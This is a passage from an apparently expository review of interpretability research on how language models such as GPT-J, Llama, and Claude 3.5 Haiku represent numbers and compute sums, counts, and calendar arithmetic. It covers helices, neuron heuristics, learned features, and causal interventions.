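The first step should lose almost nothing. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at a can't depend on b. Each layer therefore has only 100 different activations, one for each value of a, and 100 components can describe them completely. The compression happens in the regression, which replaces these activations with a formula that has only eight useful entries, because sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number a.

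### What the helix preserves

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted activation into runs with a different first number and measured the rise in the logit for the original answer. They averaged this over 100 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. For comparison, they patched in the real activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a fit to the powers a through a⁹. The table gives each method's best result across layers.

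| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

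For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation, and the circles alone recover 82%. The polynomial recovers only 37%, although it has as many terms as the helix. The helix also does better than the nine principal components, which is a harder test because their values come from the real activation, while the helix is computed from only the number a and a fixed matrix.

The results are weaker evidence for the line than for the circles, because adding the line raises the score by only 0.38. The gain is small partly because the numbers only run from 0 to 99, and a T = 100 circle already gives each of them a distinct position. The regression also cannot easily separate the line from the T = 100 sine wave, since the two have a correlation of about −0.78 over this range. In the fitted matrix, their columns are noticeably similar, while most of the others are close to perpendicular.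 Tests with a wider range of numbers could separate the line from the circle, but GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently.

Several controls address the worry that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything:

- When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no useful effect on the answer.
- When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, the helix and the circles still did better than the principal components.
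- When they fitted a T = 100 helix without the numbers that end in 3, those numbers landed roughly where they should. For example, 93 landed between 89 and 95.
- When they removed the helix's directions from the activation, GPT-J's performance on addition suffered about as much as when they removed the whole activation.

The shuffling control is the most informative about the fit's flexibility, because it changes only which number goes with which activation and keeps the activations and the number of terms the same. The test with numbers ending in 3 shows that the curve is continuous but not exact, since 93 did not land between 92 and 94 as it should have. Patching shows that the helix is nearly sufficient for addition, but only the ablation shows that GPT-J depends on the helix's directions.

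The helix also fitted well for the second number, and in Pythia and Llama. In GPT-J it fitted much better after the first layer than at the embedding, so that layer probably helps build the helix.

The principal components do better than the helix in three tasks: multiplication by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16), division by 5 (5.24 against 4.55) and solving x − a = 0 (4.77 against 4.56). GPT-J's activations must therefore contain something useful for these tasks that the helix leaves out. In the division task, the polynomial does as well as the helix, perhaps because the answer changes only every five numbers, so an approximate magnitude is often enough. Solving x − a = 0 only requires the model to copy a, but the helix and the principal components, both nine-number summaries, still fall well short of the real activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses the helix for addition but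 may use other structure for other tasks.

### From two helices to one

If GPT-J turns each circle by the correct angle and adds the two positions on the line, it gets a helix for the answer. The table shows an idealised calculation of 47 + 55.

| Component | 47 | 55 | Sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 47 | 55 | 102 | The answer is near 102 |
| T = 100 | 169.2° | 198° | 7.2° | The answer ends in 02 |
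| T = 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | The answer ends in 2 |
| T = 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | The remainder after division by 5 is 2 |
| T = 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The answer is even |

This method has no separate carrying step. A person adding 7 and 5 writes 2 and carries 1, but the angle on the T = 100 circle changes a little with each unit, so it already includes the carry. The linear component is then needed only to distinguish numbers that are a multiple of 100 apart, such as 2 and 102.

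Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J carries out the addition in four stages:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last token of the prompt.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, with help from a few heads.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few more heads, read this helix and raise the logit for the answer.

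To find which parts of the model matter, the researchers measured two effects for each part. The total effect is how much the correct logit rises when they patch in the part's output from the original run. The direct effect includes only what the part adds directly to the logits, not its influence on later layers. A part with a large total effect and a small direct effect must be passing information to other parts.

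Patching just 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads at once gave 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 mostly attend to the tokens for a and b and output their helices, which later MLPs use. Five others, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, attend to the last token and pass the sum's helix to the logits. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 20 heads with helices of the kind assigned to each head, they kept almost 80% of the heads' effect.

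Most of the computation happens in the MLPs. Patching 11 of the 28, those in layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25, gave 95% of the effect of patching them all. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix for a + b fits the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect passes through later layers. From layer 19 on, the helix fits the outputs less well and more of their effect goes directly to the logits. The researchers take this as the point where GPT-J switches from computing the sum to using it to produce the answer.

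Patching the whole activation at the last token gives further evidence of a helix for a + b. At some layers, patching in a nine-term helix worked better than patching in 27 principal components. In late layers, the helix may only reflect the coming output, since a model about to write 102 must already hold a vector that favours the token 102, and the output weights for numbers may have periodic components. This explanation fits the middle layers less well, because the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 have little direct effect on the logits, so the helix there looks like an intermediate result.

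### The neurons that read the helix

Each MLP in GPT-J contains 16,384 neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, called its preactivation, and applies a simple function to the result. There are too many neurons to patch one by one, so Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated each neuron's effect from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change. They kept the top 1% of neurons across all layers, or 4,587, and replaced each of the rest at the last token with its average value. The model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly.

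The preactivations of these neurons rise and fall regularly as a and b change, and the most common periods in a + b are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers modelled each one as

N(a, b) = Σₜ [u t + Σ_T v cos(2π(t − d)/T)]

where t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, and T for 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each t has its own u, and each combination of t and T has its own v and d, so a neuron has 27 adjustable values. This is a small number for a pattern that covers 10,000 sums.

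The researchers then replaced the real preactivations with these fitted values, again holding the other neurons at their averages. The fits gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real values. This is the most detailed test of the proposed circuit, because it replaces the inputs to thousands of neurons and checks whether the model can still add. It also shows how much the account leaves out, since fitting the preactivations and averaging the other neurons both reduce performance, and the losses compound. If the 75% applies to the full set of 4,587 neurons, the simplified model answers about 60% of prompts correctly.

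The fits for neurons in layers 14 to 18 rely mostly on waves in a and in b, while those for neurons in layers 19 to 27 rely mostly on waves in a + b. This pattern matches the division into building and reading, and it doesn't depend on how well a helix fits the MLPs' outputs. About 700 neurons account for 80% of the direct effect of the whole set, and 84% of those neurons are after layer 18.

Each of these later neurons raises and lowers the scores (logits) of possible answers in a repeating pattern. For example, a neuron that responds mostly to the T = 10 wave often changes the logits with a period of 10. The patterns are more complicated than a single sine wave, so this last step is less orderly than the cosine scores in Nanda and colleagues' small network.

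### Why GPT-J misses by 10

The reading step also appears to cause many of GPT-J's mistakes. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too small and 27.9% were 10 too large. An answer that is 10 too small looks like a forgotten carry, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether such mistakes were more common when the units digits added up to 10 or more. They were not significantly more common. GPT-J made several hundred such mistakes, enough to reveal a strong link, so the result is fair evidence against forgotten carries as the main cause.

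The researchers instead attribute the errors to how the model turns the sum's helix into logits. Across all the sums, the strongest wave in the final logits most often has a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the answer also get high scores. The logits also usually fall as the numbers get larger. This would explain why answers that are 10 too small are more common than answers that are 10 too large, and why GPT-J does worse on larger sums. Errors of 10 could also come from a digit code, but the carry test makes circles the more likely source in GPT-J.

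### Would a line have been enough?

Addition is linear, so in principle a model doesn't need angles to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that representing numbers on circles protects against noise. They compare adding on a line to using a slide rule, and adding on a helix to using decimal digits.

Their evidence is the test described earlier, in which adding positions on GPT-J's number line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100. The errors came from small deviations in the positions of individual numbers. A uniform stretch of the scale could not have caused them, because the answer's position came from the same line.

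The test has no matching trial for the circles. Adding angles taken from the same activations would show whether the circles give exact answers at this level of noise. The test also uses a single line fitted after the first layer, but GPT-J could combine several noisy estimates or refine them in later layers.

### The missing multiplication and the weaker result in Llama

To combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, the model has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, as in the identities for cos(α + β) and sin(α + β). Kantamneni and Tegmark think that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 do this, but they could not isolate the multiplication. They say that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it in the one-layer network either.

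This gap matters because there are other ways to reach the same result. The Pizza algorithm adds the two points and then doubles the angle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark cite work in which an MLP does the doubling by approximating an integral. A model that used the Pizza algorithm would also have helices for a and b and a periodic code for a + b. One difference is that its signal on the T = 10 circle would fade for sums such as 12 + 37, where the units digits differ by 5, because the two points are opposite each other. The formula for the neurons has waves in a, b and a + b but none in a − b, so it isn't built to capture this fading. A direct test would be to compare the T = 10 wave in GPT-J's activations for 12 + 37 and 14 + 35, which have the same answer.

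The evidence therefore supports the claim that GPT-J relies on the circles for a and b, builds a periodic code for the sum in its middle layers, and reads the answer from that code. It is unknown whether GPT-J computes that code from the circles by multiplying cosines, as the Clock algorithm does, so the paper's statement that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm goes further than the evidence.

The claim is weaker still for Llama 3.1 8B. The helix for a works well there, but patching a helix for a + b into the last token recovered much less of the effect than in GPT-J or Pythia. The researchers suggest that the reason is Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two different weighted sums of the activation. This is plausible but not obvious, because a gated neuron could compute a product such as cos α cos β directly, which should make the Clock algorithm easier to learn. The researchers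 did not investigate further, and they expect models to combine several methods.

Models that read numbers one digit at a time, such as Gemma 2 9B, must need extra steps to assemble the digits first. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't need those steps, and there is later evidence that it uses a periodic method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that it adds in a base-10 Fourier space, with neurons that several tasks share. Nikankin and colleagues argue instead that Llama 3 8B and the other models they studied add with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each apply a simple rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite these neurons as one reason to think Llama's method differs from GPT-J's.

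## What single neurons and learned features respond to

Researchers who fit a helix or train a digit probe decide in advance which encoding to look for. They can instead find the parts of a model that matter for arithmetic and then record which numbers activate them. Nikankin and colleagues did this for single neurons, mainly in Llama 3 8B.

Their prompts had only four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and any of the four basic operations. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. By patching whole blocks, they identified all the MLPs and a few attention heads as important, six heads for addition and 20 for multiplication. To check whether these parts were enough, they replaced every other part's output with its average over arithmetic prompts. On a scale where 0 is the model with every part's output averaged and 1 is the intact model, the selected parts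 scored 0.96.

Nikankin and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to read the answer at each layer and token. These succeeded only at the last token, from layer 16 onwards, so they concluded that the MLPs in the later layers write the answer there. They patched the neurons in those MLPs one at a time and found that few had much effect. The 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for correct answers when the rest were held at their averages. That is 3,200 neurons per operation over 16 layers. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

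### Ranges, digits and remainders

An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and applied the logit lens to its vector to see which numbers' scores it raises. The table gives five of their examples from Llama 3 8B.

| Kind of rule | What activates the neuron | Numbers it raises most |
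|---|---|---|
| Range of the answer | Sums from 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256, 250 |
| Digit of the answer | Sums with 6 as the tens digit | 164, 163, 464, 363, 63 |
| Remainder of an input | Numbers that leave 2 when divided by 5 | 2, 542, 792, 979, 372 |
| Remainder of the answer | Differences divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576, 336 |
| Equal inputs | Subtracting a number from itself | 0, 000, 006, 002, 004 |

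The neuron for sums from 240 to 270 raises the scores of numbers in that range, so it contributes directly to the answer. The neuron for remainders of 2 mostly raises numbers that end in 2, even though two inputs that each leave 2 when divided by 5 have a sum that leaves 4. Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons indirect, because they seem to pass information about one input to later layers. Neurons in the first MLP also respond to simple properties of a single number. One activates for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and a third for numbers that end in 8.

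To label thousands of neurons automatically, the researchers tested each one against a list of rules. For a rule that applied to k prompts, they took the k prompts that activated the neuron most and counted how many fitted the rule. If at least 60% did, the neuron got the rule's label, and a neuron could have several labels. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule.

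The 91% figure combines strict tests with lenient ones. About half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron whose activation is unrelated to whether that number is even would score about 50% on that rule, and a slight tendency to activate on even numbers would raise its score to 60%. Only about a tenth of prompts have an answer with 6 as the tens digit, so a score of 60% on that rule is strong evidence.

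The researchers tested the labels by switching off all the neurons that shared a label. On prompts that fitted the label's rule, accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. It fell less on prompts that didn't fit. They also chose neurons separately for each prompt. For 226 − 68, for example, they would switch off neurons whose rules fitted 226, 68 or the answer, 158. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit. In copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, switching off 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage from step 23,000 to step 143,000.

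Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models they studied compute sums with a "bag of heuristics", many unrelated rules that each raise the right answer's score a little, rather than by memorising every sum or running one algorithm. The combined increase is sometimes too small. In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the questions the model got wrong had more neurons whose rules fit the question on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The difference in support was small, so it explains the errors only in part.

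### Rules of thumb or a clock?

A neuron that responds to a periodic component would pass many of the same tests. Suppose a neuron's activation is proportional to cos(2π(n − 5)/10), where n is the answer, and is zero when this is negative. Scaled to a maximum of 1, its activation is 1 for answers that end in 5, 0.81 for those that end in 4 or 6, and 0.31 for those that end in 3 or 7. The labelling test uses only the strongest activations, which all belong to answers ending in 5. The neuron would therefore get a perfect score for the rule "the answer ends in 5", although it responds only to a T = 10 wave.

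The other common rules have the same problem. A T = 100 wave that peaks at 65 is strongest from 60 to 70, from 160 to 170 and so on, so it would look like a rule for the tens digit 6. A longer wave that peaks at 165 would look like a rule for the range 150 to 180, and a neuron that responds to the linear component would look like a rule for numbers above or below some value. The labels therefore can't distinguish the two accounts, but the shape of the activation could, because a digit rule should cut off abruptly below 60 and above 69, while a wave should fade gradually.

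Some of the neurons don't fit the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. Its four waves have the same values at 100 and 200, but the neuron for differences divisible by 8 should activate for 200 and not for 100. In division, some neurons promote short lists of answers, such as 4, 5 and 7, a pattern that is also hard to produce with a few waves. These examples are from Llama 3 8B, and the first is from subtraction, so they don't contradict the evidence that GPT-J uses a helix for addition. They do show that the four waves can't explain all of Llama's arithmetic neurons.

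The claim that there is no single algorithm is harder to judge, because a clock algorithm also needs many neurons that each add a little to the scores. Seen one at a time, the neurons that read the sum's angle on a T = 10 circle would look like a bag of rules about last digits. But if they are part of a clock, they should also respond to neighbouring digits, so switching off the neurons labelled "ends in 5" should harm answers that end in 4 or 6 more than answers that end in 0. Nikankin and colleagues pooled all the prompts that didn't fit a rule, so their comparison doesn't test this.

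Kantamneni and Tegmark's neuron fits come closer to such a test. They and Nikankin's group both studied GPT-J, but on different sums. The model answered 80.5% of additions correctly when both numbers were below 100, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' range of 0 to 300. The two groups also disagree less than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests, because Nikankin and colleagues accept that some of their rules rely on Fourier components.

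### Adding 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its label unreliable. To avoid this problem, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied learned features in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million units, with a constraint that keeps all but a few of them inactive on any given token. These units, called features, tend to respond to one recognisable thing each.

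For a given prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features are active and how strongly each one drives the others. They pruned it and grouped similar features by hand. To interpret the features active in "calc: 36+59=", they plotted each one's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph has two parallel paths.

- The path for rough size goes from a feature for adding something near 57, to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, to one for sums near 92.
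- The path for the last digit goes from a feature for numbers ending in 9, to one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, to one for sums ending in 5.

The closest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. The rough path can therefore be off by several units without changing the answer, as can the long waves in GPT-2-XL.

The researchers call features such as the one for 6 and 9 lookup-table features, because they resemble entries in a memorised table of one-digit sums. The model needs an intermediate step that picks out particular pairs, because a unit that reads the two numbers directly only adds one contribution from each and activates if the total passes a threshold. Suppose such a unit activates for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, which both end in 5. Swapping the pairs to 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 leaves the combined total of the four contributions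 unchanged, so at least one of the new pairs must also pass the threshold, though their sums end in 4 and 6. Haiku uses lookup-table features for the intermediate step, while the Clock algorithm multiplies cosines and sines.

The graph describes the imitation network, so the researchers checked it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the feature for the 9 in 59, it answered 91, although by the same logic it should have answered 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. These results show that the last digit has its own path, but the edits don't control it precisely.

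The feature for 6 and 9 also activates in text with no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it activates where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It also activates in citations of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Haiku therefore uses the same last-digit code for sums in several settings, which would be surprising if it had memorised answers to arithmetic questions.

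Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for the answer in this longer conversation contained the same features as before, and nothing that matched the carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but learned its method of adding by being trained to predict text. A model's description of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence about how it encodes numbers.

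The result comes from one conversation, and a pruned graph can't prove that a carry is absent. The edit that produced 98 doesn't settle this, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Baeumel and colleagues' experiment in Llama 3 8B gives more direct evidence. Patching the units neurons changed the last digit without passing on a carry, as expected if a separate path computes the tens digit from the rough size. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among the successes.

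### Counting characters on a curved line

Features for "near 57" or "near 92" may be pieces of something continuous, even though they look like separate items in a list. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a clear case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a task with no written numbers. Old emails, source code and legal documents often have a fixed line width. To predict where a line will end, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens.

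The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted line breaks at the correct positions with high probability. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. As with Zhu and colleagues' probes, many codes could produce this score, and Haiku's code was not a straight line.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie on a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of their variation. In the three strongest directions, the curve looks like a helix. It differs from GPT-J's helix because the researchers found it by plotting the averages, rather than building it from a line and waves with chosen periods.

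Ten learned features respond to the number of characters in the line. On one prompt, where the line had reached 42 characters, two were active, one that responds to about 35 to 55 characters and another that responds to about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, much as people's sense of quantity becomes coarser for large numbers. The sum of the ten features, each weighted by its strength, closely reproduces the 150 points, with slight kinks where the curve passes a feature's direction.

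The segments follow from how learned features work. A feature has one direction and a strength that can't go below zero. If the counts lay on a straight line, one feature could represent them all by growing stronger. On a curve, each direction matches only the part of the curve that points roughly the same way. The network is trained to rebuild each activation from few features, so it learns directions spaced along the curve, and two neighbouring features together represent the points between them. A researcher who looked at only one of these features would see a rule about a range, like those in Llama 3 8B. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same object.

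They explain the curve as a trade-off between space and precision. Giving each of the 150 counts its own direction would take far too many dimensions, while a single line would put neighbouring counts too close together. Six dimensions let the curve bend back and forth, which keeps neighbours apart without making the activations very large. As a side effect of this bending, the similarity between two counts' activations falls below zero as the counts get further apart, then rises above it again, like a wave that dies out.

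*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives similar ripples mathematically for words on a continuum, such as years. If how often two such words appear together depends only on their distance on the continuum, their coordinates in word embeddings are sines and cosines of their position. The periods depend on the length of the sequence, so ripples in a number curve need not be related to the base-10 periods of 2, 5 and 10.

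The curve is also too imprecise for exact arithmetic. Probes that predicted the exact count after layer 1 were typically off by five characters. An error that size would make a sum wrong, but it often doesn't affect where a line should break, because the next word usually either fits easily or is clearly too long.

Haiku uses the curve to predict line breaks. Removing the curve's directions in an early layer made these predictions much worse and hardly affected others. The researchers also took a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. Making this edit only within the six directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

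### Comparing two counts

To decide whether a line is almost full, the model uses attention heads to compare the current count with the line width, which it records at the newline tokens. A head scores each earlier token by multiplying coordinates from the current token with coordinates from the earlier one and adding the products.

If the character count and line width were each encoded along a straight line, the attention score would be their product, which doesn't determine how much room is left. For example, 40 × 100 and 50 × 80 are both 4,000, but the first line has 60 characters left and the second has 30. With curves, a head can rotate one set of positions relative to the other, and some of Haiku's heads rotate the count so that it lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads attend most strongly to the previous newline when the line is almost full, whether the width is 50 or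 150.

This resembles the last step of the Clock algorithm, where a score depends on the difference between two angles. It also shows a large language model multiplying coordinates of two quantities, though the product determines how much attention a token gets instead of producing a sum.

One such head is too coarse to track the number of characters left precisely. For example, one head's output was about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, each most sensitive over a different range. Their outputs add up to a curve along which the numbers of characters left are evenly spaced, and two dimensions capture 92% of the curve's variation.

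In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary drawn from the averages scored 0.91 for predicting line breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hindupur and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Qwen's comparisons of two numbers.

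Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without learned features, and made little progress. They later realised they had trained probes for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of the current position and the line width. A practical advantage of learned features is that researchers don't have to guess the right quantity.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking study in openly available models and also found features whose activation rises and falls over a range of positions. However, the automatic descriptions that researchers often use to label features frequently omitted these features' role in counting. A description based on the texts that activate a feature may mention the subject of those texts and leave out their position in the line.

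### Learned features for the size of written numbers

Numbers written in text don't seem to have a tidy curve like the one for character counts. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They tested four ordered quantities: the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, the position of a table cell, and the size of numbers in web text. They measured size by order of magnitude, so all numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 counted as one value.

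For the two Gemma models, they used public sets of learned features, checked four layers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation varied with the quantity. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its average, and monotonic if its activation only rose or only fell as the quantity grew. Of the top 20 features for number size, 12 were selective at the best layer of Gemma-2-2B and 10 at the best layer of Gemma-2-9B. None was monotonic at any layer they checked in either model. In Gemma-2-2B, 15 of the top 20 features for bracket depth were selective and 4 were monotonic.

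The stronger evidence against a curved number line is that the features for number size had erratic activations instead of rising and falling smoothly, and that the averages for the nine orders of magnitude showed no clear order along their main directions. These averages needed four or five directions to capture 90% of their variation, whereas those for bracket depth and table columns needed only one in the middle and later layers. The lack of monotonic features doesn't by itself count against a curved number line, because the features that tile Haiku's character curve also rise and then fall.

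The choice of labels could account for some of the disorder. Many four-digit numbers in web text are years, so a feature for dates would be selective for four-digit numbers without representing size. Numbers with eight or nine digits are rare in web text, so the averages for the largest sizes are less reliable. A linear probe for order of magnitude had an R² above 0.93 on its training examples but only 0.54 to 0.69 at the best layers on new ones, far below the scores Zhu and colleagues reported for plain addition questions. These models read numbers one digit at a time, so a probe can't detect a number's length before the last digit.

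Bassi and Tomar's result is compatible with the monotonic representations that Heinzerling and Inui found, although Bassi and Tomar contrast the two. Heinzerling and Inui searched for directions that predict a quantity, whereas the training that produces learned features has no such target. A model can have a direction along which size increases steadily even if no single learned feature points that way.

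## Months, weekdays and hours added in base ten

Months and weekdays repeat in cycles, so a model could add them by rotating around a circle, as Nanda and colleagues' small network did with numbers modulo 113. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles in larger models that looked suited to this. They grouped learned features that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected about 500 groups in GPT-2-small and 2,000 in Mistral 7B. In each model, one group arranged the weekdays in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. In Mistral 7B, "winter" fell between December and January.

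Adding months on such a circle would mean rotating around it. If January is at 30 degrees, August is at 240. Adding six months to August is a half turn, and 240 + 180 is a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of February.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 did no better than guessing, although it has the circles too. They then changed the activation at the token for the starting day or month, moving it to another day's or month's point on the circle and setting the rest to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole activation did.

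Position on the circle therefore affects the answer, but the experiment doesn't show how the models add. A model could add by rotating the circle, or it could read the day off the circle, convert it to a number and add in that form. Engels and colleagues leaned towards rotation. At the last token in Mistral's layer 25, they subtracted what the starting day and the number of days could each explain separately, and the remainder formed a clear circle for the answer. They took this as a sign of the Clock or Pizza algorithm. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues later found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B converts months to numbers and adds them in base ten.

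### Errors at the end of the cycle

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. For additions of at most one full cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly. For additions of up to two cycles, accuracy fell to between 65% and 71%.

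The errors cluster where the answer passes the end of the cycle. Of the 144 month questions with steps of up to 12, 66 stay within the year. Llama got all of these right, so its 26 errors all come from the 78 questions that pass December. On a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January, because both are a third of a turn. Llama's accuracy suggests that it treats the year as having a first and last month.

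The model also did badly when asked directly for modular arithmetic, in the form "What is (a + b) mod k?". Its accuracy was low for most values of k from 2 to 100, including 7, 12 and 24, and stayed below its scores for weekdays, months and hours even when the sums covered the same range. Engels and colleagues had already seen Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B fail at sums mod 7 and mod 12. Unfamiliar wording could explain some of this, so the failure doesn't establish how Llama handles months, but it does make it unlikely that the model applies a general skill for remainders to the calendar.

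### Finding the directions that hold the month

To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method learns a few directions in activation space and replaces only the part of the activation along them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis.

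The search starts from a causal model, a small diagram of the variables that a researcher thinks the network computes. For months, the variables are the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. The researcher uses the diagram to predict what should happen when one variable changes. Suppose the original question is "two months after April" and a second question is "six months after October". If some directions hold the starting month, replacing the original activation's components along those directions with the second question's components should change the answer from June to December, which is two months after October.

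With h₁ for the original activation and h₂ for the second, the edited activation is

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

The columns of R are k perpendicular vectors of length 1. Training changes only R, not Llama's weights, to make the model's answer after the swap match the diagram's prediction. The researchers allowed k to be up to 8 for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and plain sums, out of the 4,096 dimensions of an activation. They trained a separate R for each variable, task and layer on 3,584 pairs of questions, and tested it on 512 other pairs.

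The swap worked best at the last token of the question, immediately before and after the MLP in layer 18. The table gives the share of test pairs for which the swap produced the predicted answer.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Amount added, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
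| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The paper's main text reports scores of over 95% for swapping the inputs in months, weekdays and hours, and the detailed scores are close to that. Just after the MLP in layer 18, the score for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 points and the answer could be swapped, so this MLP does a large part of the adding. Patching whole activations on the weekday questions gave consistent results for the steps before this MLP, with the number of days reaching the last token at layer 15 and the starting day around layer 18. For plain sums, the two inputs were harder to separate, and the researchers suggest that the model has already begun to merge them.

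The search looks for directions that give the desired result, so a high score can mislead. Geiger and colleagues found directions that seemed to represent a logical relation between two words, but later found that these directions broke down into the identities of the words. Feucht and colleagues also used only questions that Llama answers correctly. That leaves about 188 questions for months and 70 for weekdays, so their test pairs reuse questions from the training pairs. However, the scores change sharply between the input and output of a single MLP, which would not happen if the search could fit anything.

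The researchers then looked for the circle by training circular probes on the five strongest directions of variation, as Engels and colleagues had done. At the token for the starting month or day, the probes found the circle at every stage of the model. At the last token, the probes did not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present after layer 18.

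A probe limited to five directions could miss a weaker circle, and Engels and colleagues could see the one in Mistral only after subtracting other contributions. The circle's late appearance is therefore only moderate evidence that the model adds without it. Moving activations between month problems and ordinary sums provides stronger evidence.

### From August to 14, and from 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues ran Llama on "six months after August" and moved the part of its layer 18 activation that holds the answer into a run on an unrelated sum, "a + b =". To select that part, they combined the answer directions for months with those for sums. If the model adds numbers, the second run should answer 14, because August is the eighth month and 8 + 6 = 14. We would not expect any particular number if layer 18 worked in months.

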